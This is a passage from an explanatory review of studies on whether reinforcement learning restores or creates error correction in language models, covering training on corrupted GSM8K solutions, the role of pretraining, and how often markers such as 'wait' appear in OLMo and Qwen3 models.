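In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K solutions with errors carried through to the end and never corrected. When every solution was corrupted, accuracy averaged 13.8%, compared with 43.6% for clean solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised both to about 60%. Starting from just eight three-line examples with wrong sums led to 69.3% after reinforcement learning, higher than starting from the full set of clean solutions. The study scored only final answers, so it does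 not show whether the models corrected mistakes or stopped making them.

How much a model gains from training also depends on what it learned beforehand. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B improved much more under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on text rich in certain reasoning behaviors than after further pretraining on text with few of them. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), models that could not reason well enough in Korean did not learn to correct their wrong solutions in Korean.

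The best evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates error-sensitive revision is still the before-and-after comparison of OLMo-3 by Kou and colleagues. The base model already responded to errors, so reinforcement learning did not create the ability. But it did make the model more sensitive to errors, as well as readier to write markers. The rate of markers after correct steps was 38% after training, and it would have been about 58% if sensitivity had stayed the same.

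That result comes from one training recipe and from planted arithmetic errors. Training the same base model with a different form of reinforcement learning did not make "wait" more common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), words such as "recheck" became more frequent late in training on a single problem, but slightly less frequent in training on about 1,200 problems.

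Kou and colleagues started 18 runs from models that never or almost never wrote "wait", and only one model began to use it regularly. This was the closest training came to producing a new behavior. The base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly to open corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was already latent, because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. The same recipe left the word almost absent in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model.
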